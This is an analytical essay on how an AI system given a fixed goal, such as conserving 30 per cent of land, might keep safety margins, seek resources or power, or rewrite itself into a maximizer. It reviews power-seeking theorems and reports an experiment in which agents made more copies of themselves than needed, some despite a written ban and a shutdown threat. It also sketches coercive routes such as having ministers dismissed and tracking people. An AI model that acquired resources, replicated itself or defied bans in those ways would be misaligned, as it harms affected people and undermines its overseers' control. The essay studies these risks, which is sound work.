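Now let success be worth V and let each extra point of margin cost c. The system chooses m to maximize V·Φ(m/σ) − c·m. A little more margin raises the probability of success at a rate of φ(z)/σ per point, where z = m/σ and φ is the height of the bell curve at z. The best margin is the one at which the next bit of land costs exactly as much as it is worth:

V·φ(z)/σ = c

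Solving for the margin gives

m = σ √(2 ln(V / (cσ√(2π))))

With V = 1000, c = 10 and σ = 1.5, the margin is about 3.8 points and the system fails about once in 190 attempts. If land becomes ten times cheaper, so that c = 1, the margin grows only to about 5.0, because the logarithm and the square root in the formula both dampen the change. Making success ten times more valuable has the same effect, because only the ratio of V to c matters.

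This result depends heavily on the bell curve, whose thin tails make very large misses extremely rare. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom can have the same standard deviation but much fatter tails. A shortfall of 7.1 points from the aim happens once in a million times under the bell curve and about once in 500 times under the t distribution.

| Cost per point, with V = 1000 | Best margin, thin tails | Best margin, fat tails |
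|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 21.5 |

At the highest cost, the two margins are nearly equal. When land is a thousand times cheaper, the system with thin-tailed uncertainty aims for about 37 per cent and the other for more than 50. A very capable system might well find land cheap to secure, so how far it overshoots depends largely on how likely it thinks extreme outcomes are. Thin tails are a doubtful assumption for land. They would be reasonable if the total were the sum of thousands of small, independent decisions. But Russia alone has more than a tenth of the world's land, and a policy change by one government could move the total by several percentage points. A system that doubts its own forecasting model also has reason to assume fatter tails than the model gives.

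Much of the margin comes from the sudden drop in score at 30 per cent. Objective (b), the capped average, has no such drop, because a result of 29 scores almost as well as a result of 30. Under (b), an extra point of aim is worth something only in the cases where the system would otherwise fall short. If each point up to 30 is worth v, the best margin satisfies

v·P(x < 30) = c

If v is 33.3, the full 30 points are again worth 1000. The best margin is 0.8 points when c = 10 and 2.8 points when c = 1, compared with 3.8 and 5.0 under the one-or-zero score. A designer can therefore reduce overshoot by giving partial credit for near misses.

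### How much the last doubts are worth

*Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a bounded goal removes most of the motive for extreme measures. For example, a system told to build exactly one paperclip and given access to a paperclip factory has little to gain from subjugating humanity, because it already has the machine it needs.

In the land example, the best margin for c = 10 leaves a probability of failure of about 0.5 per cent, so removing all remaining doubt would be worth only about 5, half the price of another point of land. The system would reject any scheme that cost more than 5. It would also reject a scheme that had a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the whole plan but otherwise guaranteed success. Even without a cost term, a system maximizing P(x ≥ 30) would reject this second scheme, because it would raise the risk of failure from about 0.5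 per cent to 1 per cent.

Both restraints fail when a measure adds little to the system's cost term and is unlikely to backfire. Evicting farmers may meet both conditions if the cost term counts only money. The argument therefore gives strong reason to expect the system to avoid dramatic, risky schemes, but much weaker reason to expect it to avoid harmful ones that are quiet and reliable. Spare money and equipment can serve as insurance, just as spare land can.

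### Making the result less uncertain

A system can also become surer of success by reducing σ. In the table of aims, halving σ halves the margin at every level of confidence. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the aim falls from 34.6 to 32.3, which frees more than three million square kilometres for other uses.

The probability of success is Φ(m/σ), where m is the margin above the target and σ is the uncertainty. A small cut in σ raises this probability as much as adding z times that amount to the margin, where z = m/σ. At 95 per cent confidence, cutting σ by a tenth of a point has the same effect as adding 0.16 points of land, while at one failure in a million it has the same effect as adding 0.48. Reducing uncertainty therefore becomes more valuable relative to adding land as a system becomes surer of success. A system that ends close to 30 per cent may have put its effort into reducing uncertainty,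 so ending there is not in itself a sign of restraint.

Whether this is benign depends on how the system does it. Suppose the system pays for yearly satellite surveys and publishes them. If a survey in 2028 finds illegal clearing in a reserve, the authorities have two years to respond, and the system doesn't have to hold several million extra square kilometres in case of clearing it can't see. Publishing the surveys informs everyone without restricting their choices. It helps meet the target only if someone can act on the findings in time, since a shortfall discovered on the last day of 2030 would be too late to fix.

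But much of the uncertainty is about what people will do. A parliament may abolish a park, a mining company may win a court case, and villagers may return to land they used to graze. The system could reduce this uncertainty by paying villagers fairly for a lasting agreement, or by having ministers dismissed, tying up the company in litigation and tracking everyone who enters a reserve. All of these reduce σ in the formula. The formula does not distinguish learning what people will do from limiting what they can do, so the objective or some outside rule has to make that distinction.

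### An agent that keeps counting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014), and a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies sets out the argument. An AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips appears to have made them. Its evidence comes from cameras, counters and memory, all of which could be wrong, so a sensible reasoner would never assign zero probability to having failed. Because the AI has no other goal, it makes more paperclips in case some are missing. It might also build an enormous computer to check whether it has failed in some obscure way.

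Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its count is wrong, success is worth 1000, and each recount has a 90 per cent chance of catching an error in time to fix it. The first recount is worth 9. If it finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 0.1 per cent, so a second recount is worth about 0.9. A third is worth about 0.09. If each recount carries a penalty of 1, the AI recounts once and stops, but with no penalty it keeps recounting forever.

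The example also assumes that the recounts are independent. A camera that misidentifies bent wire as paperclips will do so every time, so the doubts left after many recounts are mostly about faults common to all of them. Removing those doubts requires a different camera, a different method, or an examination of the AI's own reasoning. Repeated checking can therefore lead to larger and more unusual projects even as the chance of error becomes tiny.

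One proposed remedy is to let the AI stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure that it has met the target. Bostrom replied that nothing guarantees it would reach 95 per cent in a way that a human would find natural. An acceptance test has the same problem, because it leaves undefined how the system passes. The commentary does not settle whether the argument is right, because it is hard to say how seriously to take such remote possibilities when the agent is vastly more capable than we are.

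The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investments in infrastructure less worthwhile. The land target's deadline provides some of this protection. If the score depends only on the share of land at the end of 2030, nothing the system does in 2031, including a recount, can change it. Bostrom's paperclip goal has no such date, and neither does an instruction to conserve 30 per cent of land "as soon as possible".

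### Factories that discharge less than their permits allow

People and firms keep margins too. American factories and sewage works need permits to release waste water into rivers, and the permits limit pollution. One limit is on biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes will take from the water as they break down the waste. The limit is an exact maximum, and a plant gets no official credit for staying far below it. Discharges vary for reasons that managers only partly control, such as the weather and the health of the bacteria in the treatment tanks.

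*Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz, 2001) reports that the limit was usually 30 milligrams per litre as a monthly average, while concentrations were often around 6. Plant managers and regulators explained the gap as protection against an unexpectedly bad month. To test this explanation, Horowitz examined 764 plants whose discharges showed no lasting shift between 1992 and 1999, because their remaining variation was more likely to be beyond the managers' control. Plants with more variation polluted less on average, and the effect was large. *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* (Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, 2006) also found lower median discharges at more variable plants in nationwide monthly data, and called this strong evidence for a safety margin.

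But the margin accounts for only part of the gap. Horowitz predicted that plants with no random variation would still discharge only about 60 per cent of what their permits allowed. For the median plant, the estimated chance of a violation in a given month was below 1 per cent. Horowitz attributes the remaining gap mainly to pressure from local communities, and perhaps to managers who could not judge their plants' true performance from such variable readings. Between 10 and 25 per cent of the plants did not overcomply at all.

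Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied how far mills stay below their pollution limits when violations become more costly. They followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states over 14 years. The mills released less than 40 per cent of the oxygen-demanding waste that their permits allowed and about 30 per cent of the suspended solids, and only about 1 per cent were in violation in an average month. When a state fined one mill, other mills in the state cut their discharges over the following year, by about 6 per cent for oxygen-demanding waste and 8 per cent for solids. Even mills with low discharges reduced them further. The fines were rare and averaged about $32,700, so the mills were probably responding to what they learned about the regulator from a fine.

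Shimshack and Ward's theory has the same form as the margin equation. If the fine is a fixed sum, the benefit of polluting slightly less is proportional to how often discharges fall right at the limit, which is the φ(z)/σ term. If the fine grows with the size of the violation, the benefit is proportional to the probability of a violation, as in the capped average. They did not use a bell curve, because many mills' discharges had a long upper tail. About half of the violations for oxygen-demanding waste came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the limit.

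Random variation explained how discharges of oxygen-demanding waste responded to fines, but not how discharges of solids did. The same treatment removes both, so solids may have fallen partly because mills were trying to avoid violations for oxygen-demanding waste. A mill may therefore be far below its limit for solids without aiming to be, much as the cheapest reserve that protects enough marsh may include more forest than needed.

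These studies support the margin model's prediction that the distance from the limit grows with variation and with the threat of punishment. They are weaker evidence of how far an AI system would go. Treatment costs the mills money and their managers have other things to do, so the margins stop growing at some point even though nobody designed a stopping rule.

The permits also suggest a way to shrink margins. Horowitz expects that enforcing daily limits would reduce discharges further, while enforcing annual averages would let them rise, because good and bad months would partly cancel out. Trading permits would shrink margins even more, since a plant could discharge its full allowance on average by selling permits in good months and buying them in bad ones. Scoring the land target on a four-year average would likewise let good and bad years partly cancel out. If the yearly errors were independent,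 σ would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the 95 per cent margin from 2.5 points to 1.2. The actual reduction would be smaller, because a park that a government cancels one year is usually still missing the next.

### Margins near a tipping point

The manager of a paper mill knows exactly where its limit is, but the manager of a shallow lake does not know its tipping point, the level of fertilizer that will turn it murky. The margin then has to cover uncertainty about both the result and the tipping point. If the two uncertainties are independent, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2, the combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and the 95 per cent margin grows to 4.1, from 2.5 when only the result is uncertain. Better monitoring of farms reduces the uncertainty about the result, and ecological research reduces the uncertainty about the tipping point.

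Planetary boundaries apply this kind of caution to the whole Earth. They are proposed limits on pressures such as climate change and nutrient pollution that together define a "safe operating space" for humanity. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) notes that scientists place these boundaries at the lower end of the range in which a tipping point might lie. Placing them requires a judgement about how much risk to accept, which science alone cannot settle. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* later proposed limits for climate, the biosphere, fresh water, nutrients and air pollution that also account for human well-being.

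Barfuss and colleagues asked whether a manager who balanced costs and benefits would keep such a distance. In their model, the environment is either prosperous or degraded. When it is prosperous, low pressure brings a modest reward with no risk of collapse, while high pressure usually brings a larger reward but may cause the environment to collapse into the degraded state. A degraded environment brings no reward, and its recovery requires low pressure and luck. A cautious policy always applies low pressure, while a risky policy applies high pressure whenever the environment is prosperous.

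They judged each policy by three standards:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total of rewards, with later rewards discounted.
- It is sustainable if every state it eventually visits has an expected value above a chosen minimum.
- It is safe if it eventually stays in the prosperous state.

All eight combinations of meeting and missing the three standards occur, so meeting one does not guarantee meeting another. The cautious policy is always safe, but it is not sustainable if its modest reward is less than people need. The risky policy can count as sustainable, even though it is never safe, if collapse is rare and the manager gives enough weight to rewards after recovery.

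The conflict between optimal and safe policies matters most for margins. Suppose a risky policy earns a reward of 1 until collapse, a cautious policy earns 0.5, the manager discounts rewards by 3 per cent a year, and recovery is impossible. Under the formula of Barfuss and colleagues, the risky policy is worth about 0.38 if collapse typically comes after 20 years and about 0.60 if it comes after 50, while the cautious policy is worth 0.5. In the second case the risky policy is optimal even though it almost certainly leads to permanent collapse, because discounting shrinks a loss that far away. Less discounting would reverse this example, but Barfuss and colleagues found that conflicts among the three standards remain in their model even without discounting.

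Across all parameter values in the model, the three standards agreed on a policy in about 45 per cent of cases. When they disagreed, the most common combination was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These proportions treat every parameter value as equally likely, so they do not show how often real ecosystems behave this way. Barfuss and colleagues also made rough estimates for three real cases. For farmland that degrades over about a century and takes about 300 years to recover, the optimal policy was very likely to be neither sustainable nor safe. The climate was near the boundary between agreement and conflict, and the result for fisheries was unclear.

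Their result complicates the use of a cost term to restrain an AI system. The cost that stops a system managing land from aiming for 60 per cent could lead a system managing a lake to accept the lake's eventual collapse. Barfuss and colleagues suggest first restricting the choice to safe and sustainable policies, then picking the one with the highest economic value. Objective (d) has a similar form but replaces their strict safety condition with a probability.

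### When a buffer is worth having

In ecology, a careful manager should often want a large margin, because a harmful change like the lake's is hard to reverse. A fishery may lose its stock for decades if it takes slightly too many fish, but only some of this year's income if it takes slightly too few. When the tipping point is uncertain and crossing it could do such lasting damage, a manager would be reckless to aim exactly at the best estimate.

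This defence applies much better to pollution under Target 7 than to the 30 per cent of Target 3. Since 30 per cent is not an ecological threshold, a four-point margin there mainly protects the score. The extra land may still be good for wildlife, but a cost-minimizing system would choose the kind of remote, unproductive places where governments already put their parks. If the system had to meet several targets together, it would need a larger margin on each, and the people who use the land would bear more of the burden.

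Even well-founded safety margins can add up to too much if each participant adds one without allowing for the others. Suppose ecologists think a lake will turn murky at some pollution level between 60 and 100 units, and a regulator sets the limit at 60. An AI system told to stay below the limit with 99.9 per cent confidence, and whose results have a standard deviation of 5, will aim for about 45. The regulator's limit already allowed for the uncertainty about the lake, so farmers have to cut their fertilizer use further only to make the system surer of meeting the limit. A designer can avoid some of this by telling the system why the limit is 60, and by asking for a low probability of a murky lake instead of a low probability of exceeding 60.

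## Whether a fixed target gives a system reasons to acquire resources

Besides holding extra land, a system can guard against missing a land target by holding money to replace parks that governments cancel, computers to forecast which governments will waver, and influence to change their minds. These resources are more flexible than land because they can help with problems the system did not foresee. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argued more generally that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence so that it can keep working towards the goal. Supporters of the thesis usually list acquiring resources as another of these intermediate goals.

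For a target with an end point, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system is not certain to meet the target.
2. More money, land, computing power or influence would raise its chance of success.
3. Acquiring these things costs the system little, as its objective measures cost.
4. Nothing else in the objective forbids acquiring them.

If all four hold, a maximizer will acquire resources.

### Testing the premises

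The first premise holds for the land target until the deadline at the end of 2030. A species target can leave doubt for longer, because a frog that nobody has seen for ten years could still survive in one remote valley. If the score depends on whether the frog died out by 2030, a search in 2031 could reveal the answer but not change it. But if the score depends on an official assessment due in 2032, the system still has a reason to pay for surveys or to influence the assessors.

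More resources do not always help, though the second premise is clearly true at first. Raising the conserved share of the world's land from 17 to 30 per cent means adding about 19.5 million square kilometres, an area larger than Russia, and that takes money to buy land, pay rangers and compensate farmers. But a foreign fund rich enough to buy a tenth of a country would alarm its parliament, which might ban such purchases. And no amount of money can save a species whose few remaining animals are too old to breed.

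With area targets, control over land is part of the goal as well as a resource. Target 3 requires land to be "effectively conserved and managed", so someone has to be able to decide what happens there. If the conserved share is 25 per cent, a system that gains control of another forest is making progress toward the target. An overseer could not tell from the purchase alone whether the forest would also provide income or bargaining power. The same is true of money under Target 19, which is to raise it.

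A land target also limits a system's acquisition of some other resources. Mines, power stations and data centres take up space, so a system that must keep 30 per cent of the land conserved could not cover the whole planet with computers. It could still cover the other 70 per cent without lowering its score. A species target restrains the system more, because many threatened species live outside reserves.

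The downside of acquiring resources depends on a system's objective as well as its abilities. People sometimes argue that a superintelligent agent would keep acquiring resources because they would be so easy to get. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent does not want, so calling the downside small already assumes something about the agent's desires. We know the objective in the case of the bare land target, and the only downside is a lower chance of reaching 30 per cent. Spending money on computers lowers that chance only while the plan still needs the money for parks.

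The fourth premise fails for most people. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The restraints in the full text of Target 3 would limit a land system in a similar way, but the bare instruction to reach 30 per cent omits them.

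### Below, at and beyond the threshold

The strength of the incentive depends on how likely the system already is to succeed. Let p be its probability of success with what it has, and q the higher probability it would have with more resources. Let r be the probability that the attempt to get them backfires and makes the target unreachable. If the objective has no cost term, the attempt is worth making when

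(1 − r) × q > p, or equivalently r < 1 − p/q

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the highest risk of backfiring the system would accept. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | q | Highest acceptable risk of backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, with 20 per cent conserved | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50 per cent |
| At the threshold, with 31 per cent conserved | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2 per cent |
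| Securely past it, with 36 per cent conserved | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.009 per cent |
| After the deadline | 0 or 1 | Same as p | None |

Until a system reaches its target, acquiring resources can help it get there. A conservation agency that had protected 20 per cent of the land and was aiming for 30 would also try to raise money and win over ministers. At this stage, a system told to reach 30 per cent has much the same incentives as one told to protect as much as possible. In this example, the system with the 30 per cent target would accept almost an even chance of ruining the whole effort to double its chance of success.

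At the threshold, resources are only insurance, and the system would refuse any scheme with more than a 2 per cent risk of backfiring. Once the system is securely past the threshold, that limit falls to about one in 11,000. Trying to take over a country's banks or land registries would be far riskier than that, though letting an existing fund earn interest might not be.

The incentive to acquire more resources shrinks as success becomes more likely, but the system keeps what it already has. If it built up a large fund and a network of friendly officials on the way from 17 to 30 per cent, it still has them at 30. The score gives it a slight reason to keep them and no reason to give them up. A designer could change this by penalizing the system each year for what it holds, instead of only once for what it acquires.

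### A million paperclips

Bostrom describes an AI that keeps recounting its paperclips even though it is well past its threshold of a million. He argues that it could expand without limit, because more sensors and computers would let it check in more ways, and he calls this outcome "infrastructure profusion". Asking for exactly a million paperclips removes the reason to make spares but not the reason to check. *Superintelligence 12* illustrates the same outcome with only ten paperclips. A smaller number does not help, because the remaining doubt is about the count, not the AI's ability to make paperclips.

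How far the AI expands depends on how fast new infrastructure removes doubt. Suppose its chance of being wrong is 1 per cent divided by R, the number of units of infrastructure it has. If success is worth 1000 and each unit costs k, the AI minimizes its expected loss plus its costs:

10/R + kR

The best amount to build is R = √(10/k). The AI builds 10 units if k is 0.1 and 100 units if k is 0.001, and the amount grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. Cheaper land had a much weaker effect on the margin when uncertainty followed a bell curve. Nobody knows which pattern would fit an AI that doubts its own senses and memory.

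An AI with the paperclip goal also has less to lose from a failed attempt at expansion than one with the land target. If people shut it down after it has made its million paperclips, the paperclips still count. A system with the land target that has reached 31 per cent in 2028 could still lose that progress, because governments angered by its expansion can cancel the parks before the deadline.

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology first, since that would delay the milk. But this applies only until delivery. If the agent later doubts whether the carton contained milk, it has the same reason to keep checking as the paperclip AI.

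### A theorem about swapping goals

Bostrom's argument is informal, and several researchers have tried to prove something like it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends an earlier proof about agents that always choose optimally to many other ways of deciding, including satisficing. In its Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man at once if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple.

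The argument has three steps:

1. Choose a decision rule. The rule takes a value for each outcome and gives the probability that Pac-Man ends up with each one. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest value. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he goes left and dies.
2. Swap the values. If death and the cherry trade values, he goes right for the cherry. If death and the apple trade values, he goes right for the apple. One set of values that favours death therefore has two variants that favour survival.
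3. Count all the variants. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death comes top in two of them and a fruit in four.

The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that whenever the rule favours A, n different swaps would each make it favour B, and that no two swaps ever produce the same assignment of values. Then, among all the variants of any assignment, at least n times as many favour B as favour A, because each variant that favours A can be matched with n separate variants that favour B. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

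Turner and Tadepalli call a rule "retargetable" if swaps can redirect it in this way. A rule that always sends Pac-Man left, whatever the values, is not retargetable. They interpret the choice of B as seeking power because Pac-Man has more options while he is alive.

The satisficer chooses at random among all outcomes worth at least a set amount. If this amount is 3, outcomes worth 10 or 5 are acceptable. In two of the six assignments, death is worth 0, so Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are acceptable, so he has an even chance of surviving. No assignment makes death more likely than survival, which is enough for the theorem to hold. The swaps work for a satisficer because its test depends only on an outcome's value.

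Averaged over the six assignments, the satisficer, the maximizer and a Pac-Man who picks an outcome at random all survive two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the share of outcomes that require it, and in this example it is no weaker for a system that optimizes less.

Ability matters because a system cannot pursue an outcome it has no way of reaching. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the learning program DQN never found its way out of the first room under any of the rewards they considered, so changing the reward could not steer it to another room. They expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, but say their results do not prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world.

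The theorem describes a tendency across many possible goals, but the designer of a land target has already chosen one. The land target gives a score of one to every possible world with at least 30 per cent of its land conserved. Swapping values gives the scores of one to other worlds, regardless of how much of their land is conserved. Almost none of the resulting goals would be a land target or anything else a person would ask for. Whether the land target itself favours acquiring resources still depends on whether resources raise the chance of reaching 30 per cent.

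If a satisficer picks at random among acceptable plans, its chance of acquiring resources also depends on which plans it considers. If 900 of 1,000 acceptable plans begin with acquiring a lot of resources, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing one of them.

### What critics of the thesis dispute

Thorstad makes a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and other colleagues, which also counts rearranged goals. He considers someone who can help an old woman across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of this person's values would favour a crime, but that does not make a crime likely, because upbringing does not assign values at random. Thorstad expects the same of reasonably well-trained AI systems, even if their training is far from perfect.

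Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we count states. In these models, shutdown is a single state with no exits, so most rearranged goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals now favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, we can't infer its behaviour from their number.

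Gallow distinguishes two easily confused claims: that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them, and that the agent has good reason to pursue them, given what it would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the money is not worth the time it would take.

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose one whose consequences are more certain. An act with one sure result is as good or bad as that result, while the value of an uncertain act is an average over many possible results, so it is less often the best. In one illustration, the probabilities of choosing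 three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later and one towards keeping one's present desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

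This is less reassuring about a land target than it may seem, because in Gallow's model, how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. Two worlds might both have 31 per cent of their land conserved and differ only in whether the system bought a satellite company, and the agent could love one and hate the other. A land target scores both worlds equally, so if buying the company would make success more likely, the system has no dislike of the purchase to weigh against that. Gallow's result for random desires can't rule out an incentive to acquire resources under a land target, and Turner and Tadepalli's result for rearranged goals can't establish that there is one.

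*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts support a dangerous form of convergence. Under the one-or-zero score, promoting the goal means raising the probability of success, so this difficulty does not arise.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one situation allows everything another allows and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every situation by power can predict what such agents will choose.

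The proof compares the power to rule out an outcome with the power to make one more likely. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely at about 11 per cent each. The second lets it raise any one of them to 25 per cent, which leaves the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that values only one outcome prefers the second.

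Tarsney adds that an agent whose outcomes cluster into good and bad mainly wants the power to reach the good group. A threshold target is the purest case. When 17 per cent of the land is conserved, most of the futures the system could reach miss the target, so it needs the power to bring about an unlikely one. At 33 per cent, most of them meet the target, and the system benefits from the power to prevent the few that don't.

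Tarsney thinks that predicting power-seeking is more useful for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they choose. Such power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to get it. The land system's prospects are already good near 30 per cent but may not be at 17 per cent, so a very capable system would have most to gain from control over governments in the early years.

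Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims, each of which needs its own argument:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents would in fact pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim is true of the land target while the share is well below 30 per cent. The second follows for a maximizer that has no other values and little to fear from opposition. Thorstad doubts that people will build such a system, partly because language models understand a good deal of what an instruction leaves unsaid. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained that this would cause unnecessary harm. But such an answer is only weak evidence of how an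 agent would act, and any model could recognize that this plan was monstrous, so it is an easier test than whether an agent would take somewhat more than a task needs.

### Agents that could copy themselves

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on a task with a clear end point. Each agent ran as a service on a computer cluster and handled requests from outside. The researchers simulated a surge in demand that raised the average response time from 50 to 150 milliseconds. They told the agent to bring the load from "unhealthy" back to "healthy", which would complete the task. The instructions did not mention copying, but the agent could run a command that created more copies of itself. Three copies were enough, and the researchers counted more than three as overuse.

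The comparison covered 21 models, with some counted twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each of the 21 had ten runs. Fourteen overused at least once, and seven did so in at least half of their runs. In total, overuse occurred in 71 of the 210 runs. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct overused every time and created an average of 6.6 copies per run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task every time and never overused. Three other models avoided overuse only because they never managed to copy themselves.

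The reasoning recorded from one small model, Qwen3-8b, suggests why some agents overshot. After the model went from one copy to two, the load still looked unhealthy. With extended reasoning, the model checked whether the new copy was running yet and whether the reading was out of date. Without extended reasoning, it was more likely to move immediately to a higher number, such as five copies. A land system faces the same choice between surveying its parks and adding more. Qwen3-8b overused in five of its ten runs with extended reasoning and seven without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

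Zhang and colleagues then told four of the models that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. In a third version, they kept this ban and added that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. For each model, the table shows how many of ten runs involved any self-copying and how many involved overuse.

| Model | No ban: copied / overused | Ban: copied / overused | Ban and shutdown threat: copied / overused |
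|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 / 6 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32b, no extended reasoning | 10 / 10 | 9 / 7 | 9 / 7 |

The ban reduced overuse in both models that had shown it before, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet fully obeyed it. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all stopped copying, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4 still copied in every run. Obeying made the task harder, because copying was the obvious way to do it, and o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never completed the task under the ban. Zhang and colleagues read o4-mini's response to the shutdown threat as a worrying sign that self-preservation can override a constraint, but the change was one more run with copying and two more with overuse.

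The experiment shows that an agent can take more than it needs for a target with an end point, and that a written ban may not stop it, but it does not show why. An agent that made extra copies as a safeguard would make fewer as it became surer that three were enough, but the researchers did not vary how sure it could be. Carelessness may explain some of the extra copies, since the instructions did not say how many were needed or penalize making more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

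Most differences between land and copies of a program make land harder to acquire. An agent can create a copy with one command and delete it with another, and nobody in the experiment owned the spare capacity or objected to its use. Land has owners and users who can refuse, go to court or elect a new government. But results also arrive much more slowly with land. The agents saw new readings within a single run, while a land system might wait a year for the next survey and could keep adding land it does not need in the meantime.

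## Whether a system that aims for enough would build one that aims for the most

The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested made copies with the same habits as the original. But a satisficer that can write software could also make something less restrained than itself. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this would often be an easy way for it to reach its target level. If so, telling a system to accept any good enough plan gives little protection, because one such plan is to build a maximizer to do the job.

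### Armstrong's argument

Let U be the quantity that matters to the system, such as the conserved share of the world's land, and suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with an expected U of at least 30. The argument has four steps:

1. In the same position, a maximizer of U produces at least as much expected U as a satisficer does. The maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes takes another.
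2. If the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its level, it would therefore also reach the level by becoming or creating a maximizer and leaving the strategy to it.
3. For a system that can rewrite its own code, making this change may be easier than carrying out a complicated strategy.
4. A maximizer is therefore an available way to reach the satisficer's level, and may be the easiest one.

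Armstrong concluded that, unless designers program very good criteria against it, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

He allowed one exception to the first step, for cases where others penalize a system for being a maximizer. A government that would sell land to a modest conservation fund might refuse to deal with an AI that aimed to acquire every hectare. The second step also assumes that the satisficer can build a system that maximizes U itself rather than something slightly different.

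Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a satisficer may build a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than the "want" in Armstrong's title. Suppose an ordinary plan would bring the expected share of conserved land to 31 per cent, and a maximizer would bring it to 55. Both options are good enough for the satisficer, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. A system that chose the option requiring the least work from itself would probably build the maximizer, while one that chose the option closest to existing government programmes would not.

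But a small chance of switching can add up, because a maximizer would not normally turn back into a satisficer, since that could lower its expected U. Suppose a satisficer keeps revising its own code, and each revision has a 1 per cent chance of replacing the acceptance test with maximization. The chance that it is still a satisficer is 37 per cent after 100 revisions and 5 per cent after 300. The system need not intend the change. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that at many steps in a system's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one. The calculation does not apply to a system that cannot alter its own code, though such a system may still be able to build another system.

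### A game show in which the satisficer has to switch

A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer needs an expected prize of nine paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten.

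Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, because nine meets her level. A maximizer would wait for the ten. Before the toss, the two expectations are

satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Remaining a satisficer fails her own test and becoming a maximizer passes it, so she rewrites herself.

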